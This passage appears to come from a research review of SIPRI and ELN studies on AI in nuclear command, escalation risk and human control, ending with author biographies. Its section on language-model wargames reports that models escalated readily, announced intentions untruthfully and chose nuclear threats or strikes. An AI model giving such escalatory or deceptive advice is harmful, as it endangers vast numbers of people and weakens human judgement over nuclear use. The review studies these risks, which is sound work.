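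Much of the other official wording comes from United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. In those talks, Britain said that human involvement would vary with the weapon, the environment and the context of use. France stressed a human chain of command. Pakistan proposed restrictions on autonomous weapons and a national mechanism for oversight. Russia considered it inappropriate to discuss "meaningful" control or degrees of human involvement. Su and colleagues treat these positions as possible guides to nuclear policy, but warn that some states hold nuclear and conventional weapons to different standards. The United States does so explicitly, asking for human control over nuclear use but only "appropriate levels of human judgment" over conventional force.

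The best Russian evidence comes from Sergei Karakaev, who commands the Strategic Rocket Forces. He told the military newspaper *Krasnaya Zvezda* in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical". He explained that the AI technologies his forces were introducing, even for some routine operations, had not been fully studied. His remarks indicate that some AI is entering the force. They also give a practical reason for keeping it out of launch decisions, but that reason could stop applying once engineers have studied the technology.

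Su and colleagues conclude that the P5 have broadly accepted human control over nuclear decisions as an implicit norm. This conclusion is well founded for the United States, Britain and France, but for China it rests largely on a statement that Xi Jinping made with President Biden in November 2024. It is weaker for Russia, which the same report lists with India, Israel and North Korea as states that have expressed no clear official stance on AI and nuclear weapons. In the absence of a clear Russian position, the team uses studies of Russian expert opinion from Western institutes, including Shakirov's bibliography for the ELN.

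### China, India and the United States in 2026

SIPRI's most recent survey, Saalman's *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (2026), covers fewer states in more depth. It looks separately at national policies, rules of conduct and weapons. Saalman read Chinese sources in the original, from government white papers to notices of university seminars, and cites Indian sources in English.

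The United States publishes its nuclear strategy and doctrine, budget documents and commanders' testimony. China's white papers state principles but give few details of how its command system works. India's most informative official document on nuclear command dates from 2003. Saalman's chapter on policy and norms devotes more than six pages to the United States, about four to China and about two to India.

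Saalman traced the phrase "relevant weapon systems" through several years of official Chinese texts. In 2021 China told the United Nations that such systems must be under human control, without naming them. In November 2024 Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A year later, a Chinese white paper on arms control went back to "relevant weapons systems". Saalman takes the return to the broader phrase as a sign that China's position is ambiguous and could change. That is a fair reading, but Xi made his statement jointly with Biden, while the white paper was China's alone, so the difference may reflect who was drafting. Saalman also compared the Chinese and English versions of the white paper and found that the English introduced a new term, "human primacy".

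Chinese scholars disagree about AI's effect on nuclear stability. A 2018 report from Tsinghua University argued that better reconnaissance could reassure governments unsure of each other's intentions. It also warned that AI could upset the balance between major powers by weakening the credibility of retaliation, even without destroying it. An academic at Dalian Maritime University wrote in 2022 that AI could make warning more reliable and help states verify arms control agreements.

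Saalman found that the Indian government has said little about AI and nuclear weapons. A defence ministry task force mentioned AI in nuclear warfare in 2018 but gave no specifics. A 2022 government report on AI in defence covers drones, cybersecurity, logistics and many other topics without using the word "nuclear". Indian envoys to the United Nations refused to discuss the subject with her. She adds that coverage of AI summits led by India once referred to the lessons of nuclear disarmament, but those references have largely disappeared from the internet. India's official texts on military AI are mostly about borders, terrorism and conventional war.

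There are many American documents, but they no longer make current policy clear. The Trump administration did not publish a nuclear posture review in 2025, so it is unclear whether the 2022 promise still stands, though nobody has explicitly withdrawn it. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, repeated the promise to the Senate in March 2025. In the same testimony he said that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making" and saw opportunities to bring it into the nuclear systems architecture. Saltini had found no such link between new AI and nuclear weapons in the 2023 debates about generative AI. Cotton clearly stated an official intention, but he did not identify a system already in use.

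### From documents to weapons

Saalman also surveyed weapons and equipment, using technical, media and industry reports to work around official silence. She argues that these sources make the three countries easier to compare, although they often do not describe what the AI does.

The strongest evidence about China comes from contracts and satellites. In 2020, Chinese military units and state companies ordered AI tools to analyse satellite images and coordinate groups of drones. In 2022, an AI-equipped Chinese satellite tracked the American aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman*. This could affect nuclear stability, since a state that can find a ship quickly may learn to find other mobile forces. As far as the evidence shows, the satellite is not part of a nuclear command system.

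There is less evidence on Chinese missiles. In the body of her survey, Saalman writes that AI pattern recognition "would" improve the DF-26 missile's ability to hit moving ships. In the summary, under a heading about AI in nuclear systems, she writes that China "has integrated" precision guidance in the same missile. The summary could be read to mean that the DF-26 uses AI, but the fuller passage does not establish this. She is more explicit about China's submarine-launched missiles, which she says do not feature in Chinese discussions of AI.

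In India, the director of a defence laboratory stated in February 2025 that it was using AI to streamline production of missiles, including the nuclear-capable Agni and Prithvi. The statement concerns manufacturing, not launch decisions. India's Rafale fighters, which can carry nuclear weapons, have equipment that processes images with AI. Saalman reasons that India's older Mirage 2000s may also have some AI because France has added it to its own. This inference is weak, since two air forces can upgrade the same aircraft differently.

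The United States has the clearest record of actually using AI, mostly outside nuclear command. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, already uses AI for modelling, design and monitoring. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that up to 15,000 scientists at the national laboratories would use its models, partly for work on nuclear weapons security. AI also appears to be used in the planning and maintenance of B-52 bombers. Saalman found no explicit mention of AI in connection with the Trident submarine missile, and notes that the guidance of the land-based Minuteman III does not learn or adapt as an AI system would.

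Her term "nuclear-related" is broad enough to include predictive maintenance for F-35 fighters and an experimental drone that flew in formation with a nuclear-capable F-15E. The survey therefore records many uses of AI with some connection to nuclear forces, and the number of entries for a country does not measure how far it has automated nuclear command.

### The three studies compared

| Study | States | Sources | Claims about actual use of AI | Stated confidence |
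|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saltini, November 2023 | P5 | Four commissioned bibliographies, American public documents, two workshops | Older rule-based software in NC3; Russian experts describe AI in guarding sites and supporting daily operations | Sure that all five want a human role; official sources give few details; grid is not exhaustive |
| Su and colleagues, October 2025 | All nine nuclear-armed states | Official statements, policy documents, scholarly writing | AI in American stockpile work, signs of it in Indian missile production; no autonomous nuclear weapon thought to be in operation | Broad agreement on risk and on the principle of human control; meaning of control unsettled |
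| Saalman, February 2026 | China, India, United States | Official documents; technical, media and industry reports | AI in American stockpile work, Chinese satellites and Indian missile production; many other uses only possible or likely | American coverage fullest, China a distant second; exact role of AI often unknown |

None of the studies identifies a deep-learning system that a state uses to advise its leaders on a nuclear launch. Such a system could exist without public evidence of it.

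### Weaknesses of the method

Governments keep the workings of nuclear command very secret. They write their public statements about it partly for their rivals, and they have reasons both to reassure and to impress. A promise to keep humans in control is easy to make when nobody outside can inspect the system. Changes in wording, such as China's between 2024 and 2025, are worth following because governments choose these words carefully. A change may mean that a government's position has moved, but readers cannot tell from it whether any equipment has changed.

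The abundance of American material also affects studies of other countries. Saalman notes that Chinese academic work on AI and nuclear systems draws on Western writings and often discusses American weapons, so a Chinese scholar's warning about AI in NC3 may be partly a comment on an American report. Outside knowledge of China's command structure also depends heavily on American work, including a study for the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research centre, and the Pentagon's annual reports on China. These may be accurate, but their publishers regard China as a military rival. The United States may lead mainly in writing about AI in nuclear forces, so the three studies do not establish that it leads in putting AI into them.

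Scholars' articles may also not reflect official policy. An academic at a maritime university may have no contact with the people who run China's missiles, and a retired Indian officer can recommend a policy that the government has never considered. All three studies usually label such views correctly, but they tend to drop the labels as their findings become more general, so that an expert consensus in one country ends up supporting a claim about what nuclear-armed states accept. The articles are better evidence of the arguments in circulation, some of which may reach officials.

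The studies also share too many authors and reviewers to count as independent confirmations of each other. Fei Su co-wrote the Chinese bibliography for the ELN and is the first-named author of SIPRI's October 2025 report. Saalman co-wrote that report before publishing her own survey. Wilfred Wan, another co-author, commented on drafts of the ELN report and of Saalman's survey. Experts in a small field tend to read and advise one another, which helps them catch errors, but a mistaken reading of a Chinese or Russian text could also pass from one study to the next.

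The three studies are thinnest on Britain, France and NATO. Saltini gives Britain and France a few paragraphs each, and Su and colleagues make scattered references to them, mostly about principles. Saalman deliberately leaves them out. None of the studies has a chapter on NATO, although the United States keeps nuclear bombs in several European countries and allied crews train to deliver them. Su and colleagues mention consultation with allies only in passing. Official reticence is part of the reason, since Saltini found only a few independent analyses that connect AI with French nuclear strategy. When asked in Parliament in February 2025 about AI in NC3, the British defence ministry answered that research to identify and reduce the risks of AI in sensitive applications was under way.

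## Papers that reason about how AI could lead to nuclear escalation

Official texts reveal little about AI in nuclear forces, so some papers start from what the technology can do and reason about how it might cause a crisis to escalate to nuclear use. SIPRI and the ELN published three such papers between September 2024 and June 2025. SIPRI's *Nuclear Weapons and Artificial Intelligence* (Chernavskikh, 2024) considered where nuclear-armed states might use recent AI and what could hold them back. The ELN's *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (Saltini, 2025) examined AI in nuclear command. SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Chernavskikh and Palayer, 2025) examined AI in conventional forces.

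Conventional forces matter here because they share equipment with nuclear forces. As Avin and Amadae had warned, an attack on one can therefore look like an attack on the other. Specialists call this entanglement. American early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, and Russia's Iskander launcher can fire missiles with nuclear or conventional warheads.

### False alarms in early warning

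One path to escalation starts when a satellite or radar picks up something unusual and a deep-learning system wrongly identifies it as a missile. If officers trust the system too much, they pass the warning up without checking it against another source. A leader who can launch on warning may then fire before anyone finds the mistake.

An enemy could also cause the error on purpose by tampering with the system's data, and the same weaknesses could make the system miss a real attack. Chernavskikh adds that operators who distrust the software may ignore a correct report.

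Researchers have repeatedly made image-recognition systems fail in these ways, so the technical part of this chain is well established. There is no public evidence that any state has put deep learning in charge of identifying missile launches. Warning systems have produced several false alarms, but no leader has fired nuclear weapons in response to one.

The best-known false alarm came on 26 September 1983, when the Oko satellites reported one missile launched from the United States, then four more. Stanislav Petrov judged the warning false. He later said that he had doubted the Americans would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and that ground radars had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for rocket engine flames. Chernavskikh and Palayer write that Petrov chose not to report the alarm, but in the more familiar account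 he telephoned his superiors and told them that the system was malfunctioning.

They use the Petrov case to argue that human judgement matters because AI, at least for now, cannot exercise doubt. That reads a lot into one incident. A simple rule that radar must confirm a satellite warning would have led to the same conclusion. Petrov's other reason, the small number of missiles, came from his general knowledge of how a nuclear war was likely to start, and a programmer would have had to think of it in advance. No one knows how often people in his position have judged correctly, either. Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, notes that publicly known incidents are only a fraction of those that may have occurred.

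Petrov was also right for a statistical reason. Real attacks are so rare that even a very good warning system will produce mostly false alarms. The numbers in the following illustration are invented:

- The chance that an attack is under way at any given reading is 1 in 100,000.
- The system detects 99% of real attacks.
- It raises a false alarm on 0.1% of readings when there is no attack.

Out of 10 million readings, 100 coincide with an attack, and the system catches 99 of them. The remaining 9,999,900 readings produce about 10,000 false alarms. An alarm therefore means a real attack in 99 cases out of about 10,099, or roughly 1% of the time. As a formula:

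P(attack | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.00001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.01

Perfect detection would barely change this result. Cutting false alarms by 90% would raise the figure to about 9%. If a second sensor with the same error rates also gave the alarm, the figure would rise to about 91%, provided the two sensors' mistakes were independent. Two AI systems trained on the same data might make the same mistakes, in which case the second would add little.

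The starting probability matters just as much. If a government in a severe crisis already puts the chance of attack at 1 in 100, a single alarm from the original system implies a 91% chance that the attack is real. An intelligence system that exaggerates the enemy's hostility could therefore make a false alarm from a separate warning system much more convincing.

### Too few real crises to learn from

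AI has few nuclear crises to learn from, and Chernavskikh observes that data are especially scarce for a world with several nuclear rivals. A system advising on a new crisis must therefore generalise from cases that may not resemble it.

Governments have classified much of what happened in past crises, so the public record may be misleading about why leaders held back. Zatsepina worries that an AI system trained on this record would give biased advice without any sign that something was missing. Developers could add classified files, but Chernavskikh points out that few people would then have the clearance to check the system, and it would be harder to say who was responsible for its advice. States also keep their nuclear threats vague on purpose, which makes them hard for the software to interpret.

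The shortage of data affects some tasks much more than others. States test missiles and launch space rockets every year, so there are many examples of what a launch looks like. There is no comparable record of what leaders intend when they move their missiles. Chernavskikh and Palayer similarly distinguish calculating where a ballistic missile will land, which follows from physics, from inferring an enemy's resolve from his actions. Researchers can only infer how badly the lack of data would distort advice in a real crisis.

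### Advice that a leader cannot check

Chernavskikh and Palayer divide military decision-support software into descriptive systems, which organise information; predictive systems, which estimate what will happen next; and prescriptive systems, which recommend an action. They argue that all three can push a leader towards escalation. A map that shows enemy units in red and leaves out the reasons for their movement may make an attack seem imminent, even though it recommends nothing.

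AI software can leave out context or make an error when the leader has no time to find out how it reached its result. Automation bias makes the answer easy to accept, especially if it is in fluent ordinary language. The leader then acts on a judgement that nobody in the chain has properly examined. For this reason, Chernavskikh and Palayer consider the gradual weakening of human judgement a greater danger than its complete removal.

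The effect of one misleading assessment depends on who has to approve a launch. In the United States, Russia and France the leader alone can order one, while China may require the agreement of a collective body. Chernavskikh and Palayer suggest requiring approval from several people at critical points. This would help much less if they all relied on the same information than if they had separate sources.

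Automation bias has been observed in many settings, including military ones, and the two researchers cite a study of the American Patriot air-defence system. But evidence on nuclear decisions is scarce, and some of it points the other way. In the ELN's 2023 tabletop exercises, many players preferred traditional systems to AI. A head of government who has been warned for years about unreliable software might be too sceptical of it. Nothing yet shows whether too much trust or too little is more likely in a real crisis.

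### Less time to decide

As Horowitz argued in SIPRI's 2019 volume, AI that speeds up conventional war can push a threatened state towards a quicker nuclear response. Its rival sees this and speeds up too. Leaders then decide with less information, and misread signals are more likely to do harm.

This matters most in countries that can launch missiles within minutes, such as Russia and the United States. Chernavskikh and Palayer think France, China and India have more protection, because France does not launch on warning and the other two usually store warheads apart from their launchers. That protection may be shrinking in China and India, since SIPRI's October 2025 study described signs that both could be moving towards faster launch.

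AI might also give leaders more time. Saltini notes that it could speed up checks of possible launches and spot launch preparations in satellite images. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so faster data processing could leave more of that time for deliberation. But commanders might instead use the time saved to prepare a faster response.

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (Johnson 2025) uses two fictional wars over Taiwan to illustrate how AI could lead to nuclear escalation. In the first, set in 2030, a Taiwanese patrol boat collides with an unmanned Chinese vessel. Chinese software classifies the collision as a provocation and recommends deploying drones and missile defences, Taiwan's systems deploy coastal missiles in response, and a limited nuclear exchange follows within 48 hours. In the second, China invades Taiwan, and an American ship's AI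 system mistakes a reconnaissance swarm for an attack and fires first. China then carries out a limited nuclear demonstration before its operators fully understand the situation.

The early steps in both stories are plausible, but Johnson says little about the steps that matter most. He does not explain how the first war gets from coastal missiles to nuclear weapons. The second story requires China to carry out a nuclear order without real human consideration, which Xi Jinping said in 2024 should not happen. Johnson also cites a 2022 wargame by the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, in which both sides crossed red lines they did not know about. The wargame supports his fear of a war over Taiwan, but it does not show that AI would make such a war more likely to turn nuclear.

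### Tracking and striking second-strike forces

AI that helps find submarines and mobile launchers is more threatening when combined with precise conventional missiles, because a state might then attack its rival's retaliatory forces without using nuclear weapons. The rival could widen the conditions under which it would use its nuclear weapons, or fire them first in a crisis for fear of losing them. The state with the better AI might also become bolder and attack nuclear forces it would previously have left alone.

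There is good evidence that states are working on using AI to track submarines. Chernavskikh describes an American project that used commercial machine learning to detect underwater threats from unmanned vehicles and took only a year to develop. Australia, Britain and the United States are studying how AI could help them track Chinese submarines faster, and China has invested in an unmanned vehicle for hunting submarines. None of this proves that anyone can reliably find a submarine on patrol.

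Ukraine has already used AI-enabled drones against Russian bomber bases and an early-warning radar, which are nuclear-related targets. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine names drones among the aerospace attacks that could lead to nuclear use, and Chernavskikh and Palayer treat this as a sign that Russia is concerned about such raids. Russia did not respond to the raids with nuclear weapons. One case of restraint does not disprove the chain of escalation, but it shows that a state can suffer strikes on its nuclear forces without using nuclear weapons.

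Chernavskikh and Palayer also acknowledge that an attacker needs enough weapons to destroy silos, airfields and submarines at nearly the same moment, and that software does not supply those weapons. They expect large and varied arsenals to remain secure in the near term, but smaller forces, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, are more exposed. They think worries about American conventional weapons are probably one reason for China's nuclear build-up. If so, fear that nuclear forces would not survive an attack is already affecting arsenals, before anyone has shown that AI can find the targets.

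Saltini describes a related problem called the security dilemma, in which one state's attempt to protect itself makes others feel less safe. A state that sees a rival adopt AI may adopt it too, develop cyberattacks against it or change its own doctrine.

### Simulations with language models

Both Saltini and the SIPRI researchers cite an experiment in which language models played governments. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues invented eight nations and had the same model run all of them for 14 turns. Each turn, the model chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to a nuclear attack. The team tested five models in three scenarios, which began with peace, an invasion or a cyberattack, and ran each combination ten times.

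All five models escalated to some degree, often in sudden jumps. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat sometimes used nuclear weapons, though in at most about 0.2% of their actions. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never did, but a version of GPT-4 without the usual training in safety and following instructions chose nuclear actions about 7% of the time. Rivera and colleagues called their work a proof of concept, and Saltini notes that developers could probably train models to behave differently.

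Chernavskikh and Palayer misreport this experiment. They write that the models often chose more escalatory options than human participants, but Rivera and colleagues had no human participants and only compared their results with earlier wargames. Lamparth and colleagues did compare models with national-security experts in 2024, in a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, but the game had no nuclear options.

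Two experiments from 2026 used newer models. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in 21 nuclear crises. Each side announced what it intended to do, truthfully or not, and then both chose their moves at the same time. The simulation occasionally replaced a move with a more aggressive one to represent an accident.

The models threatened and escalated readily. After a nuclear move, the other side reduced its level of violence only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17% of the games without a deadline and in all of those with one. Full nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the accident rule escalated moves that were already extreme.

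Payne's setup probably encouraged some of this. Every game ended with a winner, and the prompts gave one of the leaders a risk-tolerant character, so part of the aggression may come from playing the role. His scale also ranks a threat of all-out nuclear attack above the use of a tactical weapon, so in some games a model may have passed the tactical threshold by making a threat, without any nuclear strike.

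In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked simpler questions on a much larger scale. Experts at the company Scale AI and the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington wrote 151 scenarios. Half concerned escalation, and the rest concerned arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Eight AI models advised a named state by choosing from a short list of options, and each model answered every prompt five times.

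| Study | Set-up | Size | Nuclear choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues, 2024 | Eight invented nations run by one model, 14 turns | Five models, three scenarios, ten runs each | 0% to 0.2% of actions by safety-trained models; about 7% by an untuned one |
| Payne, 2026 | Two models as rival leaders, up to 40 turns | Three models, 21 games | Level of tactical use reached in 64% to 86% of a model's games |
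| Jensen and colleagues, 2026 | One multiple-choice question, real states | Eight models, 380,560 answers | Threat or use in 8% to 23% of escalation answers |

The last column does not show a trend over time, because the three studies counted different things. A single nuclear threat in a long game counts fully in Payne's figure but would barely change Rivera's. Most of the nuclear answers that Jensen and colleagues recorded were threats. GLM, the Chinese model with the highest rate, threatened nuclear force in 22% of its answers and used it in about 1%.

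The more useful result may be that all five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, even though only the order of the options and the randomness in the models' answers changed between runs. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when they advised North Korea. Three chose nuclear options more often when the prompt said that the state's survival was at stake and mentioned a nuclear strike as an option. Jensen and colleagues stress that there was no correct answer to grade against, so they cannot say which of these differences are sensible.

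These experiments support the claim that a language model may give escalatory or unstable advice. They don't test how leaders would respond to that advice, because no human leader received it. Testing this would require officials to work through a simulated crisis with and without a model, ideally one whose errors the organisers knew beforehand. All three studies also used general commercial models, which a military would probably adapt before using.

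### The case that AI could lower the risk

Zatsepina summarises the arguments that AI could make deterrence more stable. Better software might catch false alarms that older systems would miss. Faster analysis could help a government understand what a rival is doing, and simulations could train leaders for a crisis. AI could also help inspectors check whether states comply with arms control agreements. She argues that these benefits depend on transparent algorithms, agreed procedures and mutual trust, which are rare among nuclear rivals.

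Her answer works well for arms control, which needs the other side's cooperation, but less well for early warning, because a country can reduce its own false alarms without trusting anyone. In the invented example above, cutting the false-alarm rate by 90% made each alarm about nine times as credible, but leaders would still have been wrong to act on a single one. The safest improvement would be to add AI as an extra check on existing sensors, with people free to disregard it.

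Saltini similarly thinks AI is most useful in narrow tasks where a second system and a human can catch its mistakes. She proposes as a minimum condition that its failure must never have catastrophic consequences. This condition is hard to apply, because an error in an intelligence system far from nuclear command could still influence a nuclear decision. She also suggests that invented or unrealistic outputs could be useful in wargames because they would surprise officers. Chernavskikh, by contrast, fears that a system used in a wargame may only repeat what is already known.

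### Why nuclear forces may adopt AI slowly

Some of the obstacles are technical. Chernavskikh lists unreliable output, opaque reasoning and vulnerability to cyberattack, and adds that protecting a system against deception often makes it worse at spotting new threats. In November 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then the American deputy defence secretary, said that most commercial systems based on language models were not yet mature enough to meet the Pentagon's principles. Models have improved greatly since, so her judgement is weak evidence about current ones. Jensen and colleagues found that models' answers still vary when the same question is repeated.

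Military organisations also have reasons to delay adopting AI. Nuclear command relies on old equipment that would need extensive changes before it could work with a large modern AI model. Armed forces value reliability and security over speed, and some experts expect them to keep rule-based software in nuclear systems because its behaviour is predictable. Separate offices may also hold data that they do not share.

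Resources also differ between countries. Chernavskikh reports that by the end of 2023 developers had created 109 large general-purpose models in the United States, 20 in China and 8 in Britain. A state that wants a secure model for its nuclear forces may not want to depend on foreign companies, but building its own takes advanced chips, which sanctions make hard for Russia to obtain. Some nuclear-armed states may decide that the benefit is not worth the cost.

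These reasons apply mostly to large models placed directly in nuclear command, and do much less to slow the use of AI in surveillance, cyber operations or conventional targeting, where several of the escalation chains begin. Rivalry could also lead states to set caution aside, since Saltini expects them to adopt AI partly out of fear of falling behind.

### Work by the IISS, RUSI, Chatham House and the Hague Centre

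The two SIPRI papers and Saltini's brief cite no IISS publication. Johnson cites one article from the institute's journal *Survival*, Kenneth Payne's "Artificial Intelligence: A Revolution in Strategic Affairs?", published in 2018, eight years before Payne's crisis simulation. The IISS therefore has little visible place in this debate, despite its size and long interest in nuclear weapons. However, these citations don't cover all of its work, or what its experts discussed at closed meetings such as those on nuclear doctrine in Islamabad and New Delhi.

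RUSI appears mainly as a source on conventional war. Chernavskikh cites its commentary on the Israeli army's use of AI in Gaza and its report on Western electronics in Russian weapons. RUSI's most direct contribution on nuclear risk is Justin Bronk's essay on drones and air defences in SIPRI's 2019 volume.

Chatham House has contributed evidence on nuclear risk in general. In 2014 it published a study of near misses, in which Patricia Lewis and three colleagues concluded that the danger of inadvertent nuclear use was higher than people had thought. Chernavskikh and Palayer draw on its 2020 collection of essays on deterrence for their point that short missile flight times put leaders under pressure to retaliate.

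The Hague Centre has dealt with the subject more directly. It published Johnson's scenarios as secretariat of an international commission on military AI that the Dutch government set up in 2023. In 2023 it also published a study of how Russia's war against Ukraine could escalate to nuclear use by mistake. In March 2024 its researcher Paul van Hooft argued in a commentary that humans should stay involved before a nuclear decision as well as in the decision itself.

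## The researchers and their careers

Twelve people wrote or edited the SIPRI and ELN studies, not counting invited experts who contributed single essays. The table covers all of them except Moa Peldán Carlsson, who co-wrote SIPRI's 2020 report and was a research assistant there. The current posts come from the latest biographies that the researchers or their employers have published, and some may be out of date.

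| Author | Training | Earlier employers | Role in the studies | Present post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincent Boulanin | Doctorate in political science, Paris | None listed before SIPRI | Led the 2018–2020 project | Director, Governance of AI Programme, SIPRI |
| Lora Saalman | Anthropology, Chicago; master's, Monterey; doctorate in international relations, Tsinghua | Carnegie-Tsinghua Center; Asia-Pacific Center for Security Studies; EastWest Institute | Edited East Asian volume; co-wrote 2020 and October 2025 reports; wrote 2026 survey | Associate senior fellow, SIPRI |
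| Petr Topychkanov | Doctorate in history, Moscow State University | Carnegie Moscow Center | Edited South Asian volume; co-wrote 2020 report | Senior researcher at a Russian Academy of Sciences institute; associate at SIPRI |
| Fei Su | Korean, Minzu University; public administration, Seoul National University | None listed before SIPRI | Co-wrote 2020 report and ELN's Chinese bibliography; first-named author in October 2025 | Researcher, SIPRI (one SIPRI page has "senior researcher") |
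| Jingdong Yuan | Not listed | James Martin Center; University of Sydney | Co-wrote ELN's Chinese bibliography | SIPRI (listed as programme director and as associate senior fellow) |
| Wilfred Wan | Doctorate in political science, University of California, Irvine | Harvard's Belfer Center; UN University; UN Institute for Disarmament Research | Co-wrote October 2025 report | Director, Weapons of Mass Destruction Programme, SIPRI |
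| Vladislav Chernavskikh | Master's degrees, Monterey and Moscow | Center for Energy and Security Studies, Moscow; James Martin Center | Wrote 2024 paper; co-wrote June and October 2025 studies | Research assistant, SIPRI |
| Jules Palayer | Master's degrees, Granada and King's College London | Leiden University | Co-wrote June 2025 paper | Researcher, SIPRI |
| Alice Saltini | Master's in Russian studies; non-proliferation certificate, Monterey | Test-ban treaty organisation; ELN; Institute for Security and Technology | Wrote ELN's 2023 report, British bibliography and 2025 brief | Senior research lead, Rhode Island School of Design |
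| Héloïse Fayet | International security and journalism, Sciences Po, Paris | French Ministry of Armed Forces; French cybersecurity agency | Wrote ELN's French bibliography | Research fellow, IFRI |
| Oleg Shakirov | Master's, Johns Hopkins University | PIR Center and other Moscow think tanks; Russian Diplomatic Academy | Wrote ELN's Russian bibliography | Doctoral student, Johns Hopkins |

### The mix of disciplines

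Seven of the eleven researchers had worked for an arms control or non-proliferation organisation before they wrote about AI and nuclear weapons: Saalman, Topychkanov, Yuan, Wan, Chernavskikh, Saltini and Shakirov. Boulanin had studied the arms industry, Palayer had taught security studies and Fayet had been a government analyst. Su joined SIPRI's Beijing office as a research assistant in 2015, soon after finishing her studies.

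Several researchers are also regional specialists. Topychkanov taught the modern history of South Asian countries in Moscow, according to the European Leadership Network's *Petr Topychkanov* page, before he edited SIPRI's volume on the region. Su wrote her master's dissertation in Korean, on corruption in China. Saalman was the first American to earn a doctorate from Tsinghua's Department of International Relations and did all her coursework in Chinese, according to SIPRI's *Dr Lora Saalman* page. These skills are useful for studies that rely on Chinese and Russian sources.

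None of the eleven lists a law degree. SIPRI does employ specialists in the law of war, such as Laura Bruun, but they have mostly written about autonomous weapons. The nuclear studies contain little about law, perhaps as much because of their subject as their authors' training, since no treaty governs AI in nuclear command.

Only Fayet lists a job in a national ministry. Saalman taught for three years at the Asia-Pacific Center for Security Studies, a US Defense Department institute in Hawaii, and Shakirov worked at the academy that trains Russian diplomats. Topychkanov's Moscow institute belongs to the state-funded Russian Academy of Sciences. None of the biographies includes a move from an institute into government.

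Four authors had worked for international bodies, three of them briefly. Saltini and Chernavskikh were interns, and Saalman spent a one-year fellowship in the department of the International Atomic Energy Agency that handles information technology for inspections. Wan worked for the UN University in Tokyo and the UN Institute for Disarmament Research in Geneva before joining SIPRI in 2022, according to SIPRI's *Dr Wilfred Wan* page.

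No one in the group lists a degree in computer science or a job building AI systems. Saalman comes closest to a technical background. According to the EastWest Institute, an American think tank where she later worked, she trained in hacking tools and the security of industrial control systems. That training is useful for judging cyberattacks on nuclear command, but machine learning is a different subject.

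### Boulanin's path at SIPRI

Boulanin has worked at SIPRI since 2014. He received his doctorate in Paris that October for a dissertation on how the European arms industry had expanded into security, according to the European Science-Media Hub's *Vincent Boulanin* page. A month later he and Tanya Ogilvie-White published a policy brief on cyber threats and nuclear dangers.

His main subject soon became autonomy in weapons. He presented a paper on it to a UN meeting of experts on autonomous weapons, and the German foreign ministry published the paper in 2016. From 2018 he led the project that combined this interest with nuclear strategy. He edited its first volume, wrote that volume's primer on AI, and was the first-named author of the final report in June 2020.

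He then turned to other questions, and in November 2020 he and his colleagues published two reports, one on how armed forces could use AI responsibly and the other on how civilian researchers could reduce the risks their work poses to peace. SIPRI's list of its AI publications contains no study devoted to nuclear weapons between June 2020 and September 2024. The list is incomplete, as it leaves out Saalman's 2026 survey, but omissions probably don't explain a four-year gap. SIPRI researchers Su and Yuan still worked on the subject in that period, publishing two reviews of Chinese literature with the ELN in 2022 and 2023.

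When SIPRI returned to the subject, most of the authors came from programmes other than Boulanin's. Chernavskikh works in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Programme, which Wan directs, and Su works in the China and Asia Security Programme. Palayer was the only author from Boulanin's programme, and he and Boulanin commented on drafts of the October 2025 report.

Boulanin now directs the Governance of AI Programme. His recent work covers the misuse of civilian AI and, in February 2026, how armed forces buy AI. According to SIPRI's *Dr Vincent Boulanin* page, he has also briefed the UN Security Council. In 2024 he became an expert member of the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, a Dutch initiative. The Hague Centre published Johnson's scenarios about Taiwan for the commission.

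### Saltini's path through several institutes

Saltini has changed employers much more often. She earned her non-proliferation certificate on a full scholarship at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies in Monterey, California. She was also a research assistant at the Middlebury Institute's James Martin Center. According to her earlier European Leadership Network biography, she interned in the external relations section of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), the Vienna body that prepares for the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests to take effect. In 2022 she held a research fellowship offered jointly by the CTBTO's youth group and the Center for Energy and Security Studies in Moscow.

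The ELN then employed Saltini as a policy fellow, and by March 2024 she was its research coordinator. The ELN presented the four national bibliographies for its 2023 study as the work of "a range of non-governmental experts", but Saltini wrote the British one, *UK thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023). She also covered the United States, so she researched two of the five states herself and relied on outside specialists for the other three.

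She had left the ELN by February 2025, when it published her policy brief. The ELN's web page for the brief lists her as an adviser on AI and nuclear policy at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit. In July 2025 the institute published a guide to NC3 that she had written with Sylvia Mishra and Philip Reiner. Mishra had also moved there from the ELN, where she was a policy adviser. She is now the institute's director of nuclear policy, according to its *Sylvia Mishra* page.

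Saltini has since moved again. The European Leadership Network's *Alice Saltini* page lists the institute among her past employers and her main post as senior research lead at the Rhode Island School of Design. She is also a research fellow at the University of Pisa and a non-resident expert at the James Martin Center, whose website still describes her as an ELN policy fellow.

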